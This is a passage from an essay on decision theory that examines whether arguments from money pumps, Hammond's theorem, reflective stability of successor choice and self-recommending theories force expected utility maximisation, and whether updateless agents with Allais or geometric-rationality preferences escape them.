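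Evidential halfers can make a similar mistake when the decision points look different. Suppose two copies see different numbers, and each gets $2 if both choose B, $1 if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. If the copy that sees 1 is confident that the other will choose A, and doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, it will choose A too. If the copy that sees 2 reasons the same way, each gets only $1. A UDT1.1 agent compares complete mappings from numbers to choices, so it chooses B for both numbers.

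## Why stability under self-choice can force expected utility

The formulas of FDT and UDT already average utilities, so these theories give an agent no reason to do so. Several attempts to justify averaging start from an agent that can choose its own future behaviour. On these arguments, an agent that follows any rule other than maximising expected utility will sooner or later give something up to restrain itself, or replace itself with a successor that behaves differently.

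### Paying to reverse a preference

In Yudkowsky's game with the switch, someone pays two cents to end up where she started. She prefers a certain $2,400 (A) to a 33/34 chance of $2,500 (B), but she prefers a 34% chance of B, which is a 33% chance of $2,500, to a 34% chance of A. Decision theorists call these Allais preferences, and no utility function can represent them.

If she maximised expected utility, preferring A to B would mean that

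u($2,400) > 33/34 · u($2,500) + 1/34 · u($0)

and her preference between the scaled-down gambles would mean that

0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.67 · u($0) > 0.34 · u($2,400) + 0.66 · u($0)

Subtracting 0.66 · u($0) from both sides of the second inequality and dividing by 0.34 gives the first inequality with its direction reversed, so no function u satisfies both.

She pays a cent before the roll to move the switch from A to B. That cent is wasted whatever the hundred-sided die shows, because the game ends if the roll is above 34, and she pays a second cent to move the switch back to A if it is 34 or less.

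Someone who foresees all this will keep the first cent, since she knows she would move the switch back. Such a person is a sophisticated chooser, meaning that she plans around her later preferences as if they were somebody else's. But foresight doesn't protect her from the money pump for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments*, given here with Yudkowsky's numbers. She holds a ticket that gives her B if the die shows 34 or less and nothing otherwise. She knows that if the die shows 34 or less, a trader will offer to swap B for A, and that she will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a 34% chance of A, which she likes less than a 34% chance of B. Before the roll, the trader offers to cancel the later swap for a cent, and she pays. She could have had the same 34% chance of B for nothing by turning down the swap when it came.

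The agent pays the cent for a precommitment. An agent that could edit its own code wouldn't need the trader, because it could rewrite itself before the roll to keep B afterwards. In either case, an agent with Allais preferences doesn't want its later self to act on them.

The pump relies on separability, which here means that after the roll she chooses between A and B as if the other 66 faces of the die had never been possible. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an otherwise rational person into such a loss in some possible situation, even one she will never face.

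This pump works only on people whose preference reverses outright. Someone might instead prefer A to B but be indifferent between a 34% chance of each. Gustafsson extends the pump to her by reducing the money in A slightly, so that she still prefers it to B. She finds a 34% chance of the reduced A worse than a 34% chance of A, and therefore also worse than a 34% chance of B. Her preference now reverses outright, so the pump works on her too. This step assumes completeness and transitivity, so the argument for the full axiom needs more premises than the argument against outright reversals.

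Allais's own gambles leave the probabilities alone and change what happens in a branch that both options share.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) uses a coin toss to determine which of the two choices such a person faces, and makes her preferred gamble in each worse by, say, a dollar. On heads, she chooses between gamble 2 and gamble 1 less a dollar. On tails, she chooses between gamble 3 and gamble 4 less a dollar. She still takes her preferred gamble either way. Before the toss, these choices together give her a 5% chance of $5 million,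 a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, less a dollar in every case. Choosing gambles 2 and 3 would have given her the same chances without the loss.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence without traders or losses. He considered how an agent behaves across all possible decision trees. A decision tree is a branching diagram in which the agent chooses at some points, chance decides at others, and each path ends in a consequence. The agent follows a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice point. Hammond's result depends on three premises.

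- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree.
- Consistency in subtrees: at any choice point, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the agent ends up with the same ones, whatever the shapes of the trees.

Consistency in subtrees amounts to separability. Consequentialism implies dynamic consistency, because any decision tree offers the same lotteries as a single choice among all its plans. The agent must therefore end up with what it would have picked if it had chosen a complete plan at the start.

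Three trees are enough to derive independence. In the first, the agent chooses between A and B. In the second, a chance event comes first, giving the agent that choice with probability p and C otherwise. In the third, the agent chooses at the start between two lotteries. The first gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and the second gives B with probability p and C otherwise. An unrestricted domain means the rule must cover all three trees. Suppose the agent takes A in the first tree. Consistency in subtrees implies that it also takes A if it reaches the choice in the second, so its behaviour in that tree produces the first lottery. The second and third trees make the same two lotteries available, so consequentialism implies that the agent must choose the first lottery in the third tree too, as independence requires.

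A person with Allais preferences takes A in the first tree and the chance of B in the third. In the second tree, taking A violates consequentialism and taking B violates consistency in subtrees. A sophisticated chooser takes A there, while an agent that has bound itself takes B.

Hammond's premises also imply a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. If the agent's choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, it maximises expected utility. Grilo (2026) posted a plain summary of these results, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which an AI model wrote and Hammond endorsed. In the comments, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that the theorem only describes how an agent's behaviour can be represented. An agent that finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily behaves like an agent that finds them equally good, so the theorem can't show that an agent ought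 to have complete preferences when it deliberates.

Decision theorists often treat a problem that unfolds over time as a single choice of plan. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, objects that real decision problems usually leave people free to change their minds. He is right about most people, but his objection has less force against an agent that can make its choice of plan irrevocable by rewriting itself.

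Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a consequence. Someone may find it worse to win nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 than to win nothing in a lottery that nobody expected to win. Her consequences must then include what she turned down, and the second and third trees no longer offer the same lotteries. Schwarz raises the general problem in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*. Dynamic arguments need the same outcome to occur at several points in a tree, which may be impossible if outcomes specify everything the agent cares about. He suggests running the argument for an agent that cares only about money and then inferring the rule for everyone else. The correct general rule must agree with expected utility for this agent, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. This argument from simplicity is weaker than a proof.

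### The retiring leader

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post that proves the theorem in its title, examines what an agent that chooses its own successor must be like. A retiring leader must appoint one of several candidates. The successor will then face one of several scenarios. Each scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available act, and an agent may pick an act or randomise. The leader knows the probability of each scenario, which is the same whoever succeeds. Each candidate therefore amounts to a lottery over final outcomes, so the leader is also choosing from a list of lotteries.

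The theorem has two axioms. The first, which the post also calls consequentialism, is that an agent's choice depends only on the list of options it is given, though it can depend on that list in any way. An agent that always takes the third option satisfies the axiom, and so does one that picks the option whose expected value is closest to 12.

The other axiom is reflective stability. A candidate is faithful if, in every scenario, it would bring about the same lottery as the leader would. If there is a faithful candidate, the leader's choice must lead to the same final lottery as appointing that candidate.

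The proof uses two setups that look identical to the leader but require different appointments. A leader with Allais preferences is the clearest example. In the first setup, the successor has a 50% chance of choosing between A and B, and a 50% chance of choosing between a 34% chance of A and a 34% chance of B. Both candidates would take A from the first pair, but from the second the faithful candidate would take the chance of B and its rival the chance of A.

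In the second setup, the successor has a 17% chance of getting to choose between A and B. There is a 50% chance that it receives $2,400 and a 33% chance that it receives nothing, whatever it would have chosen. The faithful candidate would take A, and its rival would take B.

| What the leader sees | $2,500 | $2,400 | Nothing | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 16.5% | 50% | 33.5% | Faithful | Rival |
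| Second on the list | 0% | 67% | 33% | Rival | Faithful |

The lists are the same in both setups, so the leader must choose the same way in both. In at least one setup, it then fails to get what the faithful candidate would have delivered. A leader with Allais preferences is therefore not reflectively stable.

The general proof treats lotteries as points in space, with one coordinate for the probability of each outcome. When the leader picks a point, it rejects the directions from that point to all the other available points. A stable leader can never reject a direction in one scenario and the opposite direction in another, because somebody could then build two setups like those above. The leader with Allais preferences does this when it refuses to move from A towards B in one choice and from B towards A in the other.

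We can also blend directions that a stable leader has turned down. Suppose it turned down one direction in one scenario and another direction in a second scenario. We can set up a succession in which the faithful candidate's rival would move in the first direction in the first scenario and in the second direction in the second scenario. The leader must turn this rival down too, so it turns down a blend of the two directions. We can produce any blend by varying the probabilities of the scenarios.

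The set of rejected directions is therefore convex, which means that it contains everything between any two of its members. So is the set of their opposites, and the two sets have no members in common. By the hyperplane separation theorem, a flat surface through the origin divides them. With three outcomes, the surface is a line. Take the direction at right angles to it, pointing away from the rejected side. This direction has one number for each outcome, which we can call u(x). How far a lottery L lies along it is

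L(x₁)u(x₁) + L(x₂)u(x₂) + … + L(xₙ)u(xₙ)

which is the lottery's expected utility. The leader always picks an available lottery that lies as far along this direction as possible, so it maximises expected utility.

If several lotteries tie for first place, the proof uses another dividing surface within the first one to get a second utility function that breaks the ties, and so on. With n outcomes, a stable leader has n − 1 utility functions in strict order of priority. If the outcomes are death, $0 and $50, for example, it might first minimise the probability of death and consider money only when choosing between lotteries with the same probability of death. Such a leader violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no amount of money makes up for the slightest extra risk of death.

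A stable leader is also never indifferent between different lotteries. An ordinary maximiser that breaks ties by taking the first item on the list is unstable in the theorem's sense, because the faithful candidate may be second. This standard is strict, since the leader is indifferent between the two candidates.

The theorem also has a converse, that every maximiser of this lexical kind is stable. In each scenario i, the faithful candidate does at least as well by the leader's first utility function as any rival. If pᵢ is the probability of the scenario, it follows that

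Σ pᵢ · EU(faithful candidate in i) ≥ Σ pᵢ · EU(rival in i)

If the two sums are equal, the same reasoning applies to the next utility function.

The converse shows that the agents the theorem describes can exist, but it doesn't show what happens to unstable leaders. In at least one setup, such a leader will appoint a successor that behaves differently, and that successor may be unstable in some other way. The proof doesn't show that this sequence ends with a maximiser. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a satisficer, an agent content with any option that is good enough. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might equally approve of building a maximiser.

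### Theories that recommend themselves

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) gives a similar test for whole decision theories. He thinks money pumps prove too little on their own. A theory that does badly in one contrived sequence of trades may do well elsewhere, and we need a decision theory to judge whether the gains outweigh the losses. He therefore uses each theory to evaluate itself. He calls a theory self-recommending if someone who used it to choose which decision theory to follow would be permitted to choose that same theory.

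In his main test, she knows that she will choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of two possible states the world is in. She doesn't know the four payoffs, but considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each. Expected utility theory passes because it selects the option with the highest expected utility in every such choice, and so also has the highest expected utility on average.

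The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory permits Allais preferences. An agent following it values an option by starting with the worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might square the probability. Given a choice between a certain 1 and a coin toss that pays 3 or nothing, this agent values the toss at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 and takes the certain 1.

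Pettigrew calculated how several such agents would rate raising the probability to other powers when the first state has a probability of 0.3. The agent that squares the probability would prefer any exponent between about 1.2 and 2, so it wants to be less cautious. But it doesn't prefer an exponent of 1, which is expected utility theory, to its own. A risk-seeking agent with an exponent of 0.5 does prefer expected utility theory to its own rule. The results therefore count against these versions of Buchak's theory without showing that everyone who follows them would switch to expected utility. They are numerical results for particular functions, and Pettigrew has no proof that every other version fails.

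He also tests six rules for agents who can give only a range for a probability. Five fail for at least some ranges. The sixth uses the midpoint of the range, which makes the agent behave like an expected-utility maximiser with a precise probability.

Some rivals to expected utility pass Pettigrew's test. One is Maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The payoffs in the test might all be 0, so every theory has the same worst outcome and Maximin permits all of them, including itself. Pettigrew shows that Maximin still passes with an added rule against options that are never better than another and sometimes worse. But a leader using Maximin would fail the succession theorem's test, which requires the leader to secure the faithful candidate's lottery rather than merely regard that candidate as permissible.

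### One choice among complete plans

Soares's co-author Fallenstein also used to doubt money-pump arguments, because an agent might violate independence only when nobody could exploit it. In a 2012 post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein argues for the axiom in a different way. A perfect reasoner could work out in advance what it would do in every conceivable situation and write the answers in a lookup table. It would then face only one choice, among possible tables. People can't do this, so Fallenstein imagines a person with a genie that can. The person has to give the genie a formula for ranking the tables, and the ranking has to amount to a consistent direction in which to steer the world.

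Suppose a host invites her to bet on a coin that he will toss on Saturday. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that the host will be called away, in which case she gets a book instead, whatever her bet. She would bet on heads if she knew that he would be there, and she wouldn't care which way she bet if she knew that he would be away. Fallenstein concludes that she should bet on heads now.

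Fallenstein compares this with weighing evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely, and the only other result would leave its probability unchanged, we should already think the hypothesis more likely. Similarly, if one piece of news would make a plan more attractive, and the alternative would not make it less attractive, we should already find the plan more attractive.

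In Fallenstein's version, the axiom applies when some event is equally probable under both plans and leads to the same outcomes under both. The bettor's choice does not affect whether the host is called away, and if that happens, she gets the same book whichever way she bet. In the counterfactual mugging, the two plans lead to different outcomes on tails, so the axiom does not apply.

The comparison with evidence gives weaker support when an agent chooses only once. Such an agent doesn't rank its tables again when the news arrives, so it can ask why its present ranking should match the one it would form then. Fallenstein's post ends with the related question of whether the genie should apply the theory afresh at every decision or choose one complete plan and stick with it.

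### A predictor that reads the successor

In the succession theorem, every candidate faces each scenario with the same probability. This assumption fails when a predictor reads the successor's code. Suppose a successor will face Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about whether the successor would take only the full box.

| Scenario | Pay for taking one box | Pay for taking both | Probability if successor would leave the $1,000 | Probability if it would take both |
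|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Large box empty | $0 | $1,000 | 1% | 99% |

A leader that values money and chooses by the list alone would take both boxes in either scenario, so the faithful candidate would too. On average, appointing the faithful candidate is worth $11,000, while appointing a rival that takes only the large box when it is full, but both boxes when it is empty, is worth $990,010. A leader that maximises expected utility would therefore appoint the rival over the faithful candidate, so the leader isn't stable.

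The converse of the theorem fails here because the two sums in its proof no longer use the same weights for the scenarios. The faithful candidate does better than its rival in each scenario, but it nearly always ends up in the worse scenario. A causal agent that rewrites itself before the predictor's scan also chooses such a rival.

Changing the leader's rule doesn't help as long as the leader chooses by the list alone. To be stable, the leader would have to prefer a lottery that nearly always pays $1,000 to one that nearly always pays $1,000,000. It would then also have to choose the $1,000 lottery when offered the two outright, with no predictor involved. So a leader that would choose the $1,000,000 lottery outright, and prefers more money to less, can't be stable in every setup of this kind.

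A UDT agent avoids the problem by violating the theorem's first axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. When it sees the full box, it takes $1,000,000 rather than $1,001,000, but it takes the $1,001,000 from the same list of options if the choice has nothing to do with a prediction.

Hammond's trees similarly exclude such predictors, because he attaches fixed probabilities to what may follow each chance event. The predictor's decision would need probabilities that depend on what the agent would do later in the tree. If we draw the tree anyway, consistency in subtrees requires the agent to treat the full box as a plain offer and take both boxes. Pettigrew notes that his proof for expected utility theory holds only if the states of the world are independent of the option chosen, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions of the theory for future work.

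Allais preferences are still unstable in an agent that chooses by the list alone. Both setups that show this instability involve ordinary chances that are not linked to a prediction. The theorem still holds if we require stability only in setups like these.

### Listing policies instead of acts

One way to repair the theorem is to list the agent's policies instead of its acts. A scenario becomes a whole decision problem, including any predictor in it, and each item on the list is the lottery that a complete policy leads to. For Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the list then has four items.

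| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 |
| One box in either case | $990,000 |
| Both boxes in either case | $11,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $10,010 |

A leader that maximises expected money picks the first policy from this list, as does a faithful successor, so the predictor no longer makes the leader unstable. The proof still holds because it uses only the lotteries, whether they come from acts or policies. An agent that satisfies the two axioms for lists of policies must maximise expected utility when choosing among policies, with further utility functions to break ties.

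The repair works only if each problem is wide enough. In the counterfactual mugging, heads and tails have to belong to the same problem. If a blackmailer reads the successor's code before deciding whether to threaten it, the probability of a threat depends on which successor is chosen, so the problem must also include her decision. If predictors are common enough, the only wide enough problem may be the agent's whole life. There would then be only one list, but the theorem needs at least two scenarios.

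The theorem also takes as given the lottery that each policy leads to. A causal leader that has already been scanned will assign every policy the same probability of a full box, and an FDT leader will not. Both then maximise expected utility, but the causal leader builds Son-of-CDT and the FDT leader builds another FDT agent. The theorem doesn't establish which leader is right about what would follow from a policy.

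The repaired theorem still assumes separability between problems. A successor that chooses by the list alone ignores the other problems it might have been given. UDT does not require separability, since the agent can choose a single policy for all the problems together before it learns which one it will face.

Suppose such an agent has Allais preferences over complete plans. In each of the leader's two setups, it ranks the two overall lotteries and follows the plan it prefers in whichever scenario comes up. It makes the same choice in both setups, as the identical lists require. But what it would do in a scenario now depends on the whole setup, so the successor that carries out its plan is faithful both times, and the contradiction that ruled out Allais preferences does not arise.

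## Why an updateless agent may not need expected utility

An agent that settles on one policy for all its problems can have Allais preferences and never want to rewrite itself. Long before UDT, the economist Mark Machina (in 1989) and the philosopher McClennen (in a 1990 book) defended a similar view. They argued that an agent can violate independence without losing money to anyone if it carries out its plans and gives up separability.

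Machina objected that the usual argument for independence ignores the branches that did not occur and treats the agent's problem as if it began at the later choice. An agent who violates independence can have a preference between two options that depends on those other branches, so ignoring them assumes from the start that the agent is wrong to care about them.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

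The person in the earlier example prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. How much she loses depends on how she treats her own later choices. A naive chooser starts on the best plan now open to her without asking whether she will stick to it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out.

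In Yudkowsky's game, the switch is initially set to the $2,400, and moving it costs a cent. In Gustafsson's version, the agent holds the gamble and can swap it for the $2,400 if the hundred-sided die shows 34 or less. Cancelling the swap in advance also costs a cent.

| Chooser | Game with the switch | Game with the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Moves the switch and later moves it back: 34% chance of $2,400, less one or two cents | Plans to refuse the swap but accepts it: 34% chance of $2,400 |
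| Sophisticated | Leaves the switch alone: 34% chance of $2,400 | Pays to cancel the swap: 33% chance of $2,500, less a cent |
| Resolute | Moves the switch once: 33% chance of $2,500, less a cent | Refuses the swap: 33% chance of $2,500 |

The resolute chooser gets the result she ranked highest at the start of each game. She spends a cent on the switch, but it buys her the gamble she wants, and she pays the trader nothing.

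*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post that urges readers to abandon expected utility theory, originally claimed that sophisticated choosers were safe from money pumps too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that these choosers sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, as the sophisticated chooser does with the trader. The author agreed and added a note.

Another commenter showed how expensive sophisticated choice can get. An agent in Parfit's desert values its life at $1,000,000, and the driver wants $100 on arrival. The agent knows it won't pay once it reaches the city, so it can't get the ride. It would therefore give somebody $999,999 for a contract under which it receives $100.01 if it pays the driver. It would then gain a cent by paying in the city, so it gets the ride and ends up $1.01 better off than if it had died. A resolute agent gets the same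 ride for $100.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

Resolute choice has smaller drawbacks, but it isn't obvious what it means to be resolute. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six accounts of resoluteness and rejects them all. Thornley summarised the main difficulty as a dilemma in which the resolute agent either acts against its preferences at the moment of choice or has changed them.

Suppose the die has come up 34 or less, and the resolute chooser can keep the gamble or take the $2,400. If she prefers the $2,400 and keeps the gamble anyway, she is choosing what she likes less. Her plan served her ends when she made it, but Gustafsson argues that it no longer does, so she has no reason to follow it.

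Suppose instead that adopting the plan made her prefer the gamble. She then avoids paying the trader only by giving up her original preferences, and the conclusion of the money-pump argument is that she should give them up. Changing her preferences is also an extra option, and somebody could charge her for it. If the charge is more than a cent, she does better to pay the trader.

The other accounts have similar problems. If adopting a plan makes it impossible to deviate, the agent has bound itself, which the original problem gave it no means to do. If the agent cares about sticking to plans or about not being exploited, Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. In an online comment defending his similar argument for completeness, he wrote that an agent should not be concerned now that it could have chosen an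 option earlier.

These objections concern an agent that adopts a plan and must stick to it later. One reader of the 2026 post disliked resolute choice for a related reason, because it makes an agent's choices also depend on when it fixed its strategy. A UDT agent need not have adopted a plan earlier, because it derives the same policy from its prior whenever it does the calculation.

An updateless agent's preferences are about the lotteries that whole policies lead to, and they don't change when the die lands, so the second horn doesn't apply to it. The first horn applies only if the agent prefers the $2,400 after the roll. It does prefer the $2,400 when simply offered the two options, but we can infer the same preference after the roll only if the other 66 faces have become irrelevant, which is separability again. The 2026 post's author gave Thornley much the same answer.

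*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal website, turns this into a general objection to Gustafsson's arguments, which rely on separability throughout. Updateless agents do well in some problems precisely because they reject separability. A case from the comments on the 2026 post shows this advantage without the awkward feature of the counterfactual mugging, in which the agent that pays has gained nothing. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $1 whichever way it lands. If she predicts that the agent would have refused after the other result, the agent loses far more than $1. An agent that considers only what can still happen refuses after either result, so it is certain to lose the larger amount.

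This is a good reason to reject separability as a general rule, but not to reject independence, because an expected-utility maximiser that ranks policies pays the dollar. Gustafsson could also adopt a narrower rule, under which an agent ignores branches that did not occur unless its choice affects them, for instance through a prediction. In the game with the switch, nobody predicts anything and the other 66 faces pay nothing whatever she does, so the narrower rule would require her to take the $2,400 after the roll. The three-tree derivation of independence from Hammond's premises would still work under this rule.

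### Garrabrant's argument

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, thinks an updateless agent has no reason to accept even the narrower rule. In a December 2022 comment, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, he called expected utility maximisation a mistake. He said every argument for it that he knew of assumed or implied that agents who make an observation "stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Updateless agents still care about those worlds, so he saw no good argument that they should satisfy independence.

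His claim holds up well against the arguments from stability. Money pumps and Hammond's theorem explicitly assume separability, and the theorem about the retiring leader assumes that a successor ignores the problems it might have faced instead. Fallenstein's argument involves no sequence of choices, but it requires the agent's present ranking of plans to match how attractive they would look after some piece of news. Pettigrew's test makes no such assumption, but Maximin, which does not maximise expected utility, also passes it.

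Independence is a different principle from the rule that a compound lottery is equivalent to a simple one with the same final probabilities. A reader of the 2026 post treated them as the same in an argument that doesn't mention observations, taking independence to say only that a 50% chance of a lottery that is half apple and half banana is a 25% chance of each. The resolute chooser accepts that rule, and agrees that a 34% chance of playing a 33/34 gamble is a 33% chance of $2,500. She violates independence in how she ranks that lottery against others.

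Garrabrant cited Yudkowsky's argument for utility functions as an example of the mistake. Another reader objected that an agent can't affect the worlds its observation rules out, and that predictors and copies seemed irrelevant to Yudkowsky's example, which involved only a lever and a coin toss. Garrabrant agreed that they weren't directly relevant, but replied that Yudkowsky's conclusion about the coin relies on a step we reject in other cases, so we should be open to agents that refuse to take it.

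Problems involving predictors show that caring about unobserved branches can be worthwhile, but they don't show that an agent should let those branches affect its choice when nothing connects them. An updateless agent may violate independence without making any mistake that these arguments identify. But it doesn't have to, and Garrabrant said only that rational agents need not have a utility function.

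He also explained how UDT could do without one. Let L(π) be the lottery over outcomes that the agent expects from policy π, given its prior, and let ≽ be any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. The rule is then

choose a π such that L(π) ≽ L(π′) for every available policy π′

The usual version of UDT is the special case in which the preference relation ≽ ranks lotteries by expected utility. Garrabrant uses "updateless" more broadly, for any agent that does not discard possible worlds when it makes an observation.

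Before the die lands, an agent with Allais preferences wants her later self to keep the gamble. She could become an expected-utility maximiser, or she could keep her ranking of lotteries and stop updating. By her present standards, the second change is at least as good in every problem that involves only ordinary chances, because it gives her the available lottery she ranks highest. It is better whenever a maximiser would choose a different lottery. So if she can rewrite herself, she has a reason to become updateless but no reason to adopt a utility function. Garrabrant similarly thinks that systems that understand themselves and can easily modify themselves might quickly become reflectively stable, and therefore updateless, and perhaps never develop a utility function.

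### Preferring a coin toss

Allais preferences are one way to violate independence. Machina's main example, which *Money-Pump Arguments* retells, is another. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Suppose the coin comes up for Abigail. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would again prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and would keep tossing for ever. Machina thought it reasonable for her to remember that Benjamin had his chance.

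Garrabrant developed a theory of agents with preferences like this, which he calls geometric rationality. The agent has several utility functions, each with a weight. It works out a lottery's expected utility under each function and then combines the results by a weighted geometric mean, which means multiplying them together after raising each to the power of its weight. His example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who disagree about a decision too big for either to compensate the other. Suppose they have equal weights and must choose between two cities. Alice gives the first city a utility of 1 and the second 0, and Bob does the reverse. The value of a lottery L to the couple is

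V(L) = √(EU for Alice × EU for Bob)

| Option | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Value to the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second city | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The couple are indifferent between the cities, so the independence axiom requires them to be indifferent between either city and the toss. They strictly prefer the toss, which no expected-utility maximiser could do. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* points out that expected-utility maximisers are the special case in which a single utility function has all the weight. The theory also allows preferences that Buchak's rules out. In hers, the value of a gamble between two prizes always lies between the values of the prizes, so it can accommodate Allais preferences but not this couple's.

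If the couple update after the toss, they face the mother's problem. Moving to the city that won has a value of 0 and another toss has a value of ½, so they never move. An updateless couple judge each policy by its value before the first toss. "Toss once and go" has a value of ½, which no other policy exceeds, so they can toss the coin once and move to the city that wins.

Defenders of independence reply that we have described the outcomes too coarsely. According to Gustafsson, Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The mother prefers the fair outcomes and tosses the coin to get one, so she satisfies the axiom. Thornley defends Allais's subjects in the same way. Winning nothing when you had a 99% chance of a fortune may be more disappointing than winning nothing when you never expected to win, so the two are different outcomes.

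According to the 2026 post, though, if we can always add a feeling or a bit of history to the outcome, no pattern of choices could violate independence, so we can't use the axiom to show that anyone's choices are irrational. If outcomes are only sums of money or numbers of lives, the axiom does rule out some patterns of choice, but people's choices often violate it.

Gustafsson takes a position between the two. He counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. A difference in fairness therefore makes outcomes different, but the mere fact that the agent once had a better offer does not. This gives the axiom content again, but that content now depends on a theory of what it is rational to care about, and defenders of updateless agents will dispute that theory where it concerns branches that did not occur.

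The outcomes are harder to redescribe for the couple than for the mother. Alice and Bob each care only about which city they live in, so including the fairness of the toss in the outcome would give the couple a concern that neither of them has. One can still deny that a couple has preferences of its own. Garrabrant responded by asking why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't.

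A commenter proposed an experiment to separate disappointment from a real violation of independence, in which the money from Allais's gambles goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns the outcome. Nobody in the thread knew of such a study. One reader said he would still make the usual Allais choices. Another considered a version in which a friend gets $10 or $50, and chose the riskier gamble both times, which is consistent with independence. The first commenter added that a clear result might count against people's instincts rather than the axiom.

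### Ergodicity economics and the 2026 debate

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to derive the postulate from Euclid's other assumptions, until they found that geometry can be consistent without it. The post's main example of decision theory without independence is ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, which evaluates gambles by how fast an agent's wealth grows over time.

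Suppose someone with $100,000 repeatedly bets all her wealth on a fair coin flip that raises it by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round and reaches about $163,000 after ten rounds. But a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if she wins five times and loses five times, she is left with about $59,000. Supporters of the programme conclude that she should maximise the growth rate of her wealth. This means maximising the average logarithm of her wealth when gains compound, and her average wealth when they add up.

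The post claims that such an agent violates independence because the function it averages depends on its circumstances, but that this does it no harm because it is resolute. Commenters found problems with both claims. One pointed out that somebody who always maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth makes the same choices as this agent when gains compound, yet satisfies independence by construction, because her utility function stays fixed even when her policy changes with her circumstances.

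The author replied that the two agents differ when gains are additive, because the logarithm still makes her cautious and ergodicity economics does not. The commenter answered that the difference nearly vanishes for small bets, because if her wealth is W and she wins a small amount x, the logarithm rises by about x/W, which is proportional to x. The difference is real for large bets, but an agent that ignores risk may then ruin itself, which conflicts with the goal of long-run growth.

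Another commenter noted that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. The post doesn't show that a growth maximiser gives up separability, because it gives no case in which the agent follows a plan that it would abandon if it considered only what could still happen. A third commenter thought that the theory violates completeness instead, because no single transformation suits both compounding and additive gambles, so the theory can't compare one kind with the other. The author proposed applying a different transformation to each kind, but that alone doesn't explain how to compare the results.

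Economists also dispute ergodicity economics itself. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, argues that it has produced no falsifiable implications. *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, in *Econ Journal Watch*, responds to eleven authors who defended the programme against an earlier critique, and concludes that the criticism stands.

The post's defence of Allais's subjects has a simpler fault. Its author argues that an agent with a large safety net in one branch can accept more risk in the other. But as a commenter observed, Allais's subjects do the opposite, playing safe when the shared branch pays a million and taking the risk when it pays nothing. The safety net also doesn't protect the agent from losses in the other branch. In the author's example, an agent has a 90% chance of a prize C and a 10% chance of a gamble that doubles or halves its wealth. As another reader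 noticed, the agent has a 5% chance of losing half its wealth whatever C is.

The post also defends people who prefer to bet on known odds, as in a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and most people would rather bet on red than on black. The post argues that the unknown proportion lowers the expected growth rate. Its formula for someone who stakes a fraction f of her wealth and wins with probability p is

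g(p) = p · log(1 + f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f)

For a fixed f, this is linear in p, so averaging it over the possible urns gives the same result as using the average p. Not knowing the proportion therefore does not reduce her expected growth, and the argument fails.

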